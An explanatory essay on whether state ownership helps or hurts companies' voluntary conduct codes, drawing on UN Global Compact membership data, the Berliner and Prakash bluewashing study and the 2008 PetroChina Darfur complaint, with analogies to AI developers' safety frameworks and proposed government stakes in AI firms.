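# Voluntary Sustainability and Conduct Codes in State-Owned Enterprises: What Is Kept, What Is Dropped, and What It Suggests for AI Safety Frameworks

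## What is a voluntary code, and why might state ownership change its fate?

A state-owned enterprise is a company that a government controls through ownership. Governments own railways, power grids, banks and oil companies. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State‑Owned Enterprises 2024* counted 126 state-owned enterprises among the world's 500 largest companies by revenue in 2023, up from 34 in 2000. Many state-owned enterprises, like private companies, have signed voluntary codes on human rights, corruption or the climate. Whether government ownership strengthens or weakens these commitments has long been a question about oil and power companies, and since 2026 it has also been a question about AI.

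### The basic terms

State ownership comes in degrees. The Mexican government owns all of the oil company Pemex. The Norwegian government owns about two thirds of the oil company Equinor, and private investors trade the rest on the Oslo and New York stock exchanges. The Italian government holds only about 30% of the oil and gas company Eni, but no other shareholder owns nearly as much, so it has a large say in who runs the company.

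The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) defines state ownership by control, not by a fixed percentage of shares. A state controls a company if it ultimately holds most of the votes or has an equivalent degree of influence, such as the power to appoint the chief executive or most of the board. A minority stake can therefore qualify, and so can a "golden share", a special share that carries vetoes, if those vetoes are broad enough. The US government holds a golden share in U.S. Steel and can use it to block plant closures, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. Ordinary regulation does not normally count as control.

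Countries and researchers often use other definitions. Indonesia counts only companies in which the state directly owns at least 51%. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* points out that this excludes the oil company Maurel & Prom, in which the state has a substantial indirect stake through its own oil company, Pertamina. Academic studies tend to use 25% or 50% of the votes. Because national definitions vary so much, *Building a global dataset on state-owned enterprises* (Arikan, Medina and Ruiz Casas, 2026) applies its own single definition to firms across countries. The choice of definition can change a study's results. A 25% threshold includes companies like Eni, whose managers answer to many private shareholders as well as to a government, and there is no reason to expect such companies to behave like Pemex.

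A voluntary code is a published commitment about conduct that no law required the company to make. The best-known example is the UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, whose members pledge to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Companies choose whether to join, but breaking a code can still have consequences. For example, the Compact expels members that fail to file an annual report, though no court will fine a member merely for falling short of the ten principles.

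An AI safety framework is an AI developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, before any law required it. A developer might promise to test each new model for the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has it until certain safeguards work. Such a promise burdens the company in much the same way as a climate pledge. Keeping it may mean delaying a product while competitors go ahead, and most of the people it protects are neither customers nor shareholders.

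### Public stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that making the American public a partner in the leading AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". People in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's valuation that spring. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would have certain AI companies hand 50% of their equity to a public fund, with votes and board seats attached, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The White House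 had released no details of its own plans as of July. Under the OECD's test, OpenAI would still be a private company if the government held only a 5% stake, but the half of the votes and board seats in the Sanders bill could well amount to control.

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that developers built their models from humanity's collective work, so the public should own a share of the companies and vote on how they run. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) calls for public ownership of more than half, and Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of a few oligarchs. But in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes even small government stakes. He expects officials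 to end up choosing which firms and technical solutions to support, and he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, wants the state to be a referee, not the main player. Both camps argue mainly about wealth and power, and much less about what would happen to safety frameworks.

### Why state ownership might preserve a code

A company that keeps a costly promise pays now, but the benefit comes later or goes to someone else. Both the delay and the benefit going to others seem like smaller problems when a government owns the shares.

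A fund manager who dislikes this year's results can sell the shares tomorrow. If enough others do the same, a bidder may buy the company cheaply and replace its managers. A government often holds its stake for decades, which is why people call its money patient capital. The OECD notes that managers of state-owned firms may face no threat of takeover or bankruptcy, and treats this as a governance problem because both threats discipline managers. But without those threats, a manager can also spend money on a promise that takes years to pay off without risking the company.

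Suppose a refinery could stop a leak for $10 million, which would save $15 million in medical costs for people living nearby. A private owner who cares only about profit would lose $10 million by fixing the leak, while a government that owns the refinery and pays for the hospitals would come out $5 million ahead. Governments often give public goals as their reason for owning companies, so a code of conduct may do little more than put in writing what the owner already wanted.

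A government also has its own reputation to protect. Vidas Danielius, the director of Lithuania's Governance Coordination Center, which works on the governance of state-owned firms, has called it crucial for states and their companies to set a positive example for the rest of the market. The same concern could apply to AI. Quartz suggested that if Washington took a meaningful stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, its allies might ask, as Washington did about the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whether a firm so close to its government can really operate independently. A government that worried about the answer would have a reason not to interfere with a published safety framework.

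Finally, an owner with most of the votes can order compliance. The Norwegian government, for example, can outvote all the other shareholders at Equinor. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, those who want a promise kept have to win support through letters and resolutions. Sanders applies this argument to AI, writing that the government could use its voting shares and board seats to block decisions that hurt citizens. For a safety framework, that might mean government-appointed directors could stop the release of a model that had failed its tests.

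### Why state ownership might hollow a code out

A minister who can tell a state-owned company to meet its emissions target can also tell it to drop the target, and managers who owe their jobs to the minister are poorly placed to refuse. Private managers abandon promises too, but they usually have to explain themselves to investors, some of whom may have bought shares because of the promise. At a state-owned company with no outside shareholders, a phone call may be enough to end the commitment. Outsiders may never learn who made the call, because responsibility for the company runs through what the OECD describes as a complex chain of managers, board members, ownership bodies, ministries, the government and the legislature.

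Much of the pressure to follow a voluntary code comes from outsiders who can make a breach expensive. Investors can sell their shares, and banks can charge more for a loan or refuse it. They have less influence over a company that can get money from the treasury instead. *Quantifying the Role of State Enterprises in Industrial Subsidies* (2024), an OECD trade policy paper, found that state enterprises receive relatively more industrial subsidies than their private competitors. This protection from markets gives managers time to keep long-term commitments, but it also makes those commitments easier to ignore.

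Governments also have goals that are unrelated to the code or conflict with it, such as jobs in a marginal district, cheap petrol before an election, or a lead over a rival country. The government that would gain $5 million by fixing the refinery's leak might still prefer to spend the $10 million to hold down fuel prices. In AI, the competing goal is a lead over China. Axios reported that Trump, in the same remarks in which he praised the idea of public stakes, said that the United States was leading China in AI and that "we want to keep it that way". A framework that required a developer to pause would conflict with that goal. A government can also press a private company to hurry, but it cannot replace the board of a company it does not control.

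The last worry is that state ownership could weaken the threat of regulation. Companies often keep voluntary promises partly to head off binding rules, and that motive fades if such rules look unlikely. The OECD points out that governments are shareholders, policymakers and often regulators of the firms they own. Enforcement against a state-owned company sets one part of government against another. In remarks that Chalfant (2026) collected in *Debatable*, Senator Angus King sees a "built-in conflict of interest" and asks whether a government would pass a regulation that hurt the profits of a company it partly owned. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. In The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get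 a stake in AI firms*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute similarly warns that a government with a stake would concentrate on making its investment pay off.

This conflict does not depend on the state controlling the company, so it would arise even with the 5% stake that OpenAI proposed. It would affect a kind of decision the government has already made. *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the proposal became public days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the stake went ahead, the official deciding on the next delay would be ruling on a company in which the public held shares.

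Both cases assume that state ownership shields a company from markets and makes it more responsive to the government. They differ over what the government wants. Ownership should help a code survive as long as the government wants it kept, but little prevents the government from overriding the code once it wants something else more. On this reasoning, state-owned firms should vary more than private ones in how well they keep promises, rather than being uniformly better or worse, and they should break promises when the government changes or when keeping them becomes expensive. The OECD also warns that some states barely oversee the companies they own, in which case the code depends on whoever manages the firm.

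### Four tests of a promise

"Keeping" a code can mean at least four things: joining (the company signed it), reporting (it filed the reports the code calls for), conduct (it behaved as it had promised) and persistence (it maintained the commitment once doing so became burdensome).

Estmark Power is a hypothetical electricity company, 70% owned by the state. In 2018 it signs a voluntary code, promising to cut its emissions by a third by 2030 and to consult local people before building a dam. It publishes a thorough report on time every year. Meanwhile, its emissions rise by 8%, and it floods a valley whose residents first hear about the dam when the bulldozers arrive. In 2024 gas prices double shortly before an election, and the energy ministry tells Estmark to reopen two coal plants. Estmark's next report omits the 2030 target. The company succeeds at joining and reporting but fails on conduct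 and persistence.

A researcher who applied only the first two tests would mistake Estmark for a model member. This is a practical problem because those two tests are by far the easiest to apply. Membership lists and company reports are public and easy to count, while judging conduct takes emissions data, court records or on-site reporting. Judging persistence takes years, including at least one bad one, because a promise that has been easy to keep tells us little about what the company will do when keeping it becomes hard.

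The tests apply fairly easily to AI. A developer joins by publishing a framework and reports by publishing its test results. The test of conduct is whether it holds back a model that crosses one of its own limits, and the test of persistence is whether it keeps that rule after a competitor releases a similar model.

### Compared with whom?

To judge whether state ownership explains Estmark's apparently poor record, we need to compare it with the records of private power companies in the same country and year. If they also reopened coal plants and dropped their targets, the price of gas explains more than the government's 70% stake does. Perfect compliance is a poor standard for comparison because almost every company falls short of it, whoever the owner is.

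The private firm also has to be similar. State-owned companies are common in energy, transport and telecommunications, so comparing them with the average private company would partly mean comparing different industries, such as coal power and software. Size matters too, since a large firm can afford a department that writes reports. And governments do not pick companies at random. They took stakes in distressed firms during the 2008 financial crisis and again during the COVID-19 pandemic, as the OECD notes, and a company close to collapse may well drop expensive promises under any owner. Likewise, a state-owned AI developer should be compared with a private one that has impatient shareholders and fast competitors, and private developers have rewritten their safety frameworks too.

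## Do state-owned firms join the UN Global Compact, report to it and stay?

The UN Global Compact is a good first case for the four tests because state-owned and private companies sign the same commitment. More than 20,000 businesses take part.

### How membership works

To join, a company fills in an online profile and its chief executive signs a Letter of Commitment to the UN Secretary-General. According to the UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook*, the letter commits the company to implementing the ten principles, supporting the UN's development goals and reporting every year. The application form generates the letter, so all companies promise much the same thing. The Compact turns away only a few kinds of applicant, such as companies under UN sanctions and makers of tobacco, landmines or cluster bombs. Members pay an annual contribution based on their revenue.

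State-owned companies follow the same steps. The only special rule for them is clerical. The Compact puts most businesses with fewer than 250 employees in a separate category for small firms, but the United Nations' *UN Global Compact* page places state-owned companies of any size in the main "company" category. The owner state signs nothing, so if the company later obeys a minister's order to do something the principles forbid, only the company has broken a commitment to the Compact.

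The yearly report is called a Communication on Progress. Under the UN Global Compact's *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2024), it consists of a statement of continued support from the chief executive and either a completed questionnaire or an uploaded sustainability report. A parent company's report also counts for any subsidiaries linked to it in the Compact's system. The Compact posts the reports online for outsiders to judge. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure members' performance.

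Companies that miss the reporting deadline lose their membership in two stages. Under the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* (2026), members had from 1 April to 31 July 2026 to file. On 1 August the Compact labelled those that had not filed "non-communicating". They can regain active status by filing before the end of December, and the Compact will delist the rest on 1 January 2027.

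New members have longer to report because their first report is due in the calendar year after they join. A company that signed in January 2026 and never reported would remain a member until 1 January 2028. Berliner and Prakash (2014) note in *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* that until 2009 a company could file nothing for four years after joining before the Compact expelled it.

Removing a company for bad conduct is much harder. Suppose the villagers flooded out by Estmark Power, the hypothetical electricity company, complained to the Compact. Unless staff found the complaint frivolous, they would ask Estmark for written comments. If Estmark ignored them for two months, they could label it non-communicating, and after a year of silence they would delist it. If Estmark replied and denied everything, it would probably stay. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, which also sets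 out the delisting rules for companies, allows delisting for systematic or egregious abuse of the principles if the company admits it or a court finds the company guilty. Even then, delisting is a last resort, for cases where keeping the company would damage the Compact's reputation. Staff also have a general power to remove a company whose continued listing would harm the initiative.

Companies can also leave for reasons that have little to do with the principles. Some withdraw, some merge, and some are removed for not paying the annual contribution, which the Compact records as "non-responsive". To return, a delisted company must submit a valid report and a new letter from its chief executive explaining why it was delisted and what it has done about it. The Compact then carries out a due diligence review. It generally recommends that companies removed over abuses wait at least three years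 before returning, but a company removed only for not reporting can reapply at once.

The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page listed 20,587 delisted participants in April 2026, up from 19,165 in a 2025 version of the list. The total is close to the number of businesses now taking part. It includes universities and charities, which can also join, and covers every reason for delisting, including mergers, so it does not show how many companies broke their promises. When the Compact began removing members that had not reported in 2006, it accepted that a missing report does not necessarily mean a company is ignoring the principles, according to a statement carried by CSRwire.

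### Why state-owned firms join

The most direct comparison of how state-owned and private companies come to join the Compact is *Does global integration stimulate corporate citizenship?* (Dau, Moore and colleagues, 2021). It uses participation in the Compact to measure whether a company had adopted a social responsibility standard, and examines how a country's trade agreements and regulatory quality affected adoption by each type of company.

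Dau and colleagues found that private and state-owned companies respond differently, and they attribute this to whom each type answers to. In a brief on the research, they argue that private companies are accountable to national governments and institutions, and take part in international agreements to protect their reputation and competitive position. State-owned companies may escape some domestic regulation because of their government ties, and some even help write the rules. But foreigners tend to see them as extensions of the state, so their behaviour affects the country's image abroad. This is especially true of state-owned companies from emerging markets, which may face suspicion when they expand overseas.

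If this explanation is right, better regulation at home should push state-owned companies to join the Compact less than it pushes private ones, while foreign scrutiny should matter a good deal to state-owned companies. One case that fits is State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, which joined in 2006 and owns power companies in Brazil. Eskom, South Africa's state electricity company, fits less well because it mostly serves its home market, yet it joined in July 2000, the month the Compact began.

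The paper also argues that selling a state company will probably change how it treats international codes, so governments should watch the transition closely. The same reasoning suggests that a private company's motives would change if the state bought it. It would have less reason to use the code to reassure investors or regulators, and more to reassure foreign governments and customers.

The study is about joining, the easiest of the four tests to pass. A government that wants its companies to look respectable abroad can get much of the benefit from the signature alone. If Dau and colleagues are right, a state-owned company has a reason to sign and to keep filing reports, but it has a reason to change its conduct only if foreigners are likely to notice when it doesn't.

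### Who leaves

*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (Rasche and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of departures from the Compact, covering all 15,853 businesses that were active or delisted participants between 2000 and 2015. Rasche and colleagues found that small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger and publicly traded ones. Companies were more likely to stay if they had joined early or if their country had a local network, a national group that supports members.

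*Company Delistings from the UN Global Compact* (Knudsen, 2011) also found that small companies were more likely to be delisted. A company's home country made a difference too, even after accounting for size and industry. The Compact delisted fewer companies from countries with well-functioning governance institutions. To a lesser extent, companies tended to stay if their country was internationally competitive or invested heavily abroad relative to its population.

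Neither study lists state ownership among the factors that explain who leaves, and no published study appears to have compared the delisting rates of state-owned and private members. The other findings suggest opposite answers. The best-known state-owned members are large, which should help them stay, but many state-owned companies operate in countries with weak governance institutions, where Knudsen found more delistings. A fair test would have to separate the effect of state ownership from the effects of size and country.

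### Which members are state-owned?

Such a test could not rely on the ownership labels in the Compact's public member profiles alone, because many state-controlled companies are labelled "publicly listed". The UN Global Compact's *Company Information* page for Gazprom Neft, a Russian oil company, gives it this label. Its shares trade on an exchange, but the Russian state controls it through the gas company Gazprom. Lukoil, a private company, has the same label.

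The same thing happens with companies from other countries. The Compact labels Equinor publicly listed, while the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for oil, gas and mining, classes it as a state-owned enterprise in its *Assessment of Company Expectations 2025/26* (2026). Dau and colleagues use Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, as their example of a state-owned enterprise. The Compact labels Petrobras publicly listed, yet it labels the company's biofuel subsidiary state-owned.

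A company can be both listed and state-controlled, but the database allows only one of these labels. Counting only the members labelled "state-owned" would therefore miss several of the world's largest state-controlled companies and put them in the comparison group instead. These companies have private shareholders and publish accounts for investors, so they may well report more reliably than unlisted state-owned companies. Leaving them out could make state-owned members look worse than they are, and including them among private companies would make any difference between the two groups harder to see.

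The table below shows eleven participants that governments control, however the Compact labels them. Most are large energy companies. They illustrate the range of outcomes but are not a statistical sample, so they can't be used to calculate a departure rate. Most of the statuses date from between mid-2025 and November 2026. Where a year is marked "inferred", it is based on the company's next deadline, which normally moves forward once the company has reported.

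| Company | Compact's ownership label | Joined | Latest report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor (Norway) | Publicly listed | July 2000 | June 2025 | Active |
| Eskom (South Africa) | State-owned | July 2000 | 2025 (inferred) | Active |
| Petrobras (Brazil) | Publicly listed | November 2003 | 2025 (inferred) | Active |
| Sinopec (China) | Publicly listed | May 2004 | April 2025 | Active |
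| State Grid (China) | State-owned | September 2006 | 2025 (inferred) | Active |
| PetroChina (China) | Publicly listed | August 2007 | Next was due December 2023 | Delisted as "non-responsive" |
| Korea National Oil Corporation (South Korea) | State-owned | August 2007 | 2026 (inferred) | Active |
| Gazprom Neft (Russia) | Publicly listed | August 2020 | August 2021 | Non-communicating |
| Beijing Peony (China) | State-owned | December 2020 | First was due December 2021 | Delisted for not reporting |
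| Zarubezhneft (Russia) | State-owned | December 2021 | 2026 (inferred) | Active |
| Ukrnafta (Ukraine) | State-owned | December 2024 | 2026 (inferred) | Active |

Several of these companies have reported for many years. Equinor's profile lists a report for every year from 2004 to 2025. Petrobras kept filing throughout its bribery scandal, though it sent a "grace letter" in August 2016 and did not submit that year's report until November. Reporting to the Compact each year adds little work for companies of this size, because they already publish sustainability reports for other readers and the Compact accepts those.

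The three companies that lapsed did so in different ways. Beijing Peony joined in December 2020, and the Compact later expelled it for failing to report. PetroChina had been a member for well over a decade and had kept its membership despite a complaint from campaigners. It still described itself as a member in its March 2021 report, but the Compact later delisted it as "non-responsive", the handbook's term for companies that have not paid. Gazprom Neft filed one report, in August 2021, and missed the next, due in August 2024. Under the normal rules it would have been delisted in January 2025, but it was still listed as non-communicating in December 2025. Zarubezhneft, another Russian state oil company, was active in November 2026, so nationality and state control alone do not explain why Gazprom Neft stopped reporting.

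A company's Compact profile may not show that it was once removed. In 2006 the Compact removed 335 companies for missing two deadlines in a row. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive* names Sinopec among them, along with the state-owned airline Air India. Yet Sinopec's profile says it joined in May 2004 and shows no interruption, though its first listed report dates from July 2007. Measuring membership from the joining dates on the profiles would therefore give Sinopec more than two decades without a break. Petrobras's biofuel subsidiary had a shorter lapse. It was non-communicating in October 2025 and active again by February 2026.

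Sinopec's record also shows that a high grade for reporting need not mean good conduct. The Compact used to grade members' reports, and it gave most of Sinopec's reports between 2012 and 2022 its "Advanced" level. But *Sinopec* (2023), an assessment by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies, gave the company 1.5 points out of 20 on social issues, with none of the ten points available for respecting human rights. In 2023 Sinopec also filed its Compact report in "private mode", so outsiders could not read it. The Compact's 2024 policy restricts this option to companies that have recently joined. One company's score cannot show that state-owned members behave worse than private ones.

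### Does signing change conduct?

The Compact's founders expected companies to improve through learning rather than enforcement. John Ruggie, who helped design it, described it as a forum in which companies would share what they had tried and good practices would gradually drive out bad ones. Georg Kell, its first director, said in 2010 that the Compact had deliberately made it easy to join so that companies with serious problems could take part and improve. Critics predicted that companies would use their association with the UN to look better and carry on as before, which they called "bluewashing", after the blue UN flag.

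Berliner and Prakash recount that one early study, which seemed to favour the founders, found that among the world's 2,000 largest companies, members were more likely than non-members to have internal human rights policies. Joining may not have caused this difference, because companies that already care about human rights may be more likely both to write a policy and to sign the Compact. Having a policy also does not show how a company behaves.

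Berliner and Prakash tried to separate the effect of joining the Compact from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. They followed 2,950 American companies from 2000 to 2010, of which 42 had joined by the end of 2009. They measured conduct using investment analysts' ratings on the environment and human rights. The analysts recorded "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste, heavy emissions or a major labour controversy. Companies can often acquire strengths easily, but removing a concern usually means changing how the business runs. Earlier research had found that the environmental concerns were associated with real pollution, while the strengths were not.

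Their main method, called differences-in-differences, compares the change in each member's rating after it joined with the change among companies that did not join. Suppose a member's concerns score rises from 2 to 3 while the average for non-members rises from 1 to 1.3. The member's score has risen by 1 and the others' by 0.3, so the estimated effect of joining is 0.7. In simplified form, the model is:

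rating = β × membership + company effect + year effect + size and profit + error

The company effect controls for anything about a company that stays constant, such as a long-standing commitment to the environment. The year effect controls for changes that affect every company at once. β measures the remaining change associated with membership. Berliner and Prakash lagged membership by a year so that they would not credit the Compact with anything a company did before it joined.

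After joining, members' strengths rose by 1.452 on a standardised scale relative to other companies (standard error 0.267), and their concerns rose by 0.713 (standard error 0.174). Members had gained programmes and policies, but their record on the expensive problems had worsened compared with non-members. Companies that joined had more concerns than others even before joining, which suggests that some signed to repair their reputations.

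Companies might still have joined just as they were about to get worse for other reasons. Because companies tend to copy their peers, the study addressed this by predicting each company's membership from how many others in its industry had already joined, in the United States and in seven other countries. It then tested whether predicted membership was associated with worse ratings. It was, and the estimates were larger, at 5.083 for strengths and 3.530 for concerns. This method works only if the number of companies joining in an industry has no other connection with a company's conduct, which is debatable. A scandal in mining, for example, could persuade many mining companies to join and also lead analysts to record more concerns about all of them.

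The results were weaker in a model that treated the ratings as simple counts and allowed for fixed differences between companies. The effect on strengths was 0.143, with a standard error of 0.177, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect on concerns was 0.169, with a standard error of 0.088, which is borderline significant. Membership might also attract attention and lead analysts to find more problems at companies whose conduct has not changed. A further model was meant to correct for this, but it could not allow for fixed differences between companies. The sample included only 42 members, so I would not put much weight on the exact size of any estimate. The study is better evidence that joining did not reduce serious problems than that it caused new ones.

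Berliner and Prakash blame the Compact's design and compare the Compact with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme run by the chemical industry. In its early years, Responsible Care had no outside monitoring, and members appear to have done little beyond what they would have done anyway. It introduced third-party checks in 2005, and a later study they cite found that members then began to pollute less than other companies. A voluntary code can therefore affect conduct, but outside checks seem to help a great deal.

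The main study covered only listed American companies, so it provides evidence about the effects of a code without monitoring, but very little about the effects of state ownership. A state-owned company can gain goodwill just as easily from a promise that nobody checks. Whether it is more tempted to do so depends on who is watching and whether its owner wants the promise kept.

Li and Wu (2020) compared negative environmental, social and governance incidents before and after companies signed the Compact, and found that ownership matters. Private firms had significantly fewer incidents after signing, according to the summary of the research in the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* (2020). In research of this kind, "private" usually means that a company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and the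 contrast is with listed companies rather than state-owned ones, so the finding is probably not evidence against state ownership.

By that definition, a family-owned manufacturer and state-owned Pemex are both private, while Equinor and Lukoil are both public, although a government controls only Equinor. The finding may suggest that pressure from stock markets makes it harder for companies to keep their promises, which would fit the argument that patient owners help a code survive. But it could equally reflect another difference between listed and unlisted companies, such as how closely the press follows them. To isolate the effect of state ownership, a researcher would have to compare state-owned with privately owned companies within each group, using ownership data from outside the Compact's database.

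## Who answers to the code when the owner state is accused of the breach?

When campaigners accuse a private member of breaking the Compact's principles, their complaint is usually about the company that signed, but a complaint against a state-owned member may really be about its government or a state-owned parent company that never joined. The Compact faced such a complaint in 2008, when campaigners accused PetroChina of complicity in atrocities in Darfur.

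### The PetroChina complaint

PetroChina is the listed arm of the China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), which the Chinese government owns. CNPC was a major partner in Sudan's oil industry while Sudan's government was waging a war in Darfur that many people considered a genocide. CNPC had not joined the Compact. PetroChina had, but it did not operate in Sudan.

Investors Against Genocide, a Boston group, and SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, led the campaign. They argued that Sudan's government depended on oil money to pay for the war, so its main oil partner had unusual influence over it. A timeline in Investors Against Genocide's *NGOs to Further Challenge UN Global Compact to Uphold its "Integrity Measures"* (2009) starts in May 2008, when the campaigners asked the Compact to use its influence with PetroChina. In August the Compact's staff asked them to hold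 back any formal complaint until after a meeting in Sudan, where the Compact was setting up a local network. They waited until the network had launched, then filed the complaint on 15 December. That same day, the Compact asked them to withdraw it. They refused and made it public, and in January more than 80 organisations from 25 countries backed it in an open letter.

Investors Against Genocide and SOMO's *UN Global Compact complaint against PetroChina* relied on the Integrity Measures, the Compact's procedure for allegations of "systematic or egregious abuse" of its principles. It called for the Compact to remove PetroChina if the matter was not satisfactorily resolved within three months. Before any removal, the campaigners wanted the Compact to persuade the company to take up the cause of Darfur's people with the Sudanese government. Their chairman, Eric Cohen, said in Matter Network's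 *Petrochina Blasted for Indirectly Supporting Human Rights Violations* (2009) that they were not asking PetroChina to threaten to leave the country.

The Compact's director refused on 12 January. In *UN Global Compact Office Responds to NGO Letter*, Kell (2009) wrote that the same complaint could apply to many companies in conflict-prone countries, and that the campaigners had picked PetroChina largely because it had joined the Compact. He thought it wrong to expel a company for declining to lobby a host government about human rights when companies had no clear guidance on whether to do so. He added that expulsion would deny the company a chance to learn. He had passed the campaigners' letters to PetroChina and CNPC, and CNPC had written back.

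The campaigners replied that a company should be held to the principles because it had signed them. They took the complaint to the Compact's board, an advisory body whose members come mostly from business.

### Moody-Stuart's argument

Moody-Stuart (2009), the board's vice-chair, replied to the NGOs on 9 February in *Sir Mark Moody-Stuart replies to NGO letter to UN Global Compact*. He agreed that joining should not make a company immune from criticism. But the company operating in Sudan was CNPC, the signatory's majority shareholder, which had not signed. He admitted that this distinction might seem "somewhat legalistic", but argued that a subsidiary can hardly be responsible for what a non-signatory shareholder does, even one with a large majority. He said part of the complaint was addressed to CNPC's own shareholder, the Chinese government, and thought governments should discuss such matters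 among themselves, including at the UN.

The campaigners also argued that producing oil in Sudan made a company complicit because the government relied on the revenue. Moody-Stuart called this issue "much more complex and problematical" and did not settle it. He thought companies had to decide for themselves whether they could work there and still follow the principles. He doubted that the Compact would ever advocate withdrawal from a country unless the UN had imposed sanctions or given similar advice.

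On 24 July 2009, the UN Global Compact's board decided to take no further action on the complaint. According to the *Report of meeting of the Global Compact Board* (2009), the board agreed that a company could not be removed solely for operating under a repressive government, and that the Compact could not require a company to lobby a government. A particular reason it gave for taking no action was that the company in question did not belong to the Compact. The complaint had named PetroChina, which did belong, so the board must have meant CNPC.

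Moody-Stuart's point about subsidiaries is strong because a subsidiary does not control its parent. CNPC could outvote PetroChina's other shareholders, but PetroChina's managers could not tell CNPC what to do in Sudan. Punishing PetroChina for CNPC's conduct would be like punishing Estmark Power, the hypothetical electricity company, because the ministry that owns it also runs a brutal prison.

The campaigners had tried to answer this in advance. The press release announcing their open letter, Investors Against Genocide's *Petrochina Accused of Complicity in Genocide by Over 80 Civil Society Organizations* (2009), called the two companies inseparable. It cited KLD Research & Analytics, which rated companies for investors and had concluded in 2007 that investors should treat the two "as if they were a single entity". This is good evidence that money put into PetroChina could not easily be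 kept apart from CNPC's business, but weaker evidence that PetroChina could change what CNPC did.

If PetroChina and its parent, CNPC, were effectively one business, the group got the goodwill of a UN membership through PetroChina while its most controversial operations stayed outside the code. Any group could do the same by choosing which subsidiary signs. Requiring the parent to sign too would fix this, and Moody-Stuart hoped CNPC would do so in time.

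His argument is a good reason not to expel PetroChina, but it does not justify the Compact's failure to ask the company for a formal answer. The campaigners said that PetroChina had not responded to them in more than seven months. A formal case would have begun with a request for written comments, which PetroChina could have used to explain how independent of CNPC it was.

The board was also inconsistent about CNPC. It set aside the complaint against PetroChina partly because CNPC was not a member, yet it noted in CNPC's favour that the company was active in the Compact's Sudanese network. Global Compact Critics' *Global Compact Board rejects complaint and commends CNPC* (2009) quotes Moody-Stuart saying that CNPC had "been active in supporting sustainable development" there. It is hard to see why the board considered CNPC's good works but not the rest of the company's conduct.

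Some investors applied the same ten principles and came to the opposite conclusion. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, based its investment policy on them. According to Global Compact Critics' *World's third largest pension fund divests from PetroChina*, ABP asked CNPC's managers in Sudan to assess the company's effect on local people, explain how its security staff worked, open a dialogue with those affected and publish a statement on its role in the country's democratic development. CNPC replied that it did not comment on political situations. ABP eventually sold its PetroChina shares, judging that PetroChina had breached the second principle, that businesses should not be complicit in human rights abuses. An investor can make this decision without proving that a subsidiary controls its parent, because it only has to decide whether it wants to own a share of the group.

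When the Compact eventually delisted PetroChina as "non-responsive", the stated reason had nothing to do with Sudan.

### Would a private parent have fared differently?

Suppose a family-owned holding company runs a mine in a war zone, and its listed subsidiary, which makes copper wire elsewhere, joins the Compact. Moody-Stuart's point about subsidiaries would protect the wire maker as well as it protected PetroChina, and so would Kell's point that many companies work in dangerous places. In January 2009 the campaigners said that the Compact had never applied its Integrity Measures to an allegation of serious abuse, and Matter Network reported that it had never expelled a member over its conduct. The Compact was lenient with all its members, so PetroChina's continued membership is poor evidence that it favoured state-owned companies.

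The suggestion that governments should resolve the matter works differently when a state is the owner. The Compact generally declines cases that a court or government body could handle better, according to FIDH's *What is the Global Compact?*, a guide from an international federation of human rights groups. For the wire maker, this would mean passing the complaint to a government that could investigate the family's mine. For PetroChina, it meant leaving the complaint with the Chinese government, which owned the business at issue. Other governments could raise the matter with Beijing, but China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and Moody-Stuart had named UN sanctions as the most likely reason for the Compact to advocate leaving a country.

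The Compact can choose to look beyond the company that signed. In October 2017 it began delisting tobacco companies, and the rule (UN Global Compact, 2017) also covers members with a tobacco subsidiary or a stake in a tobacco affiliate. Beyond the member itself, the rule applies only to businesses the member has chosen to invest in, so it would not have caught PetroChina, whose problem was its owner.

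The Integrity Measures have changed only modestly since the complaint. The July 2009 meeting shortened the time a company has to begin a dialogue from three months to two. According to FIDH, the board also insisted on calling a complaint a "matter" to avoid raising false expectations. A 2011 United Nations document concluded that the Compact still lacked "teeth" and called for more transparent handling of complaints.

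Under the 2024 version of the policy, the UN Global Compact may, at its discretion, try to mediate, ask a local network for help, pass the case to another UN body, tell the parties about the OECD's complaints procedure for multinationals, or consult its board. Staff should open a case on their own initiative only if the company has admitted a serious abuse or a court or other competent body has found it guilty. Nobody involved should discuss a case in public until it is resolved or there is such an admission or finding.

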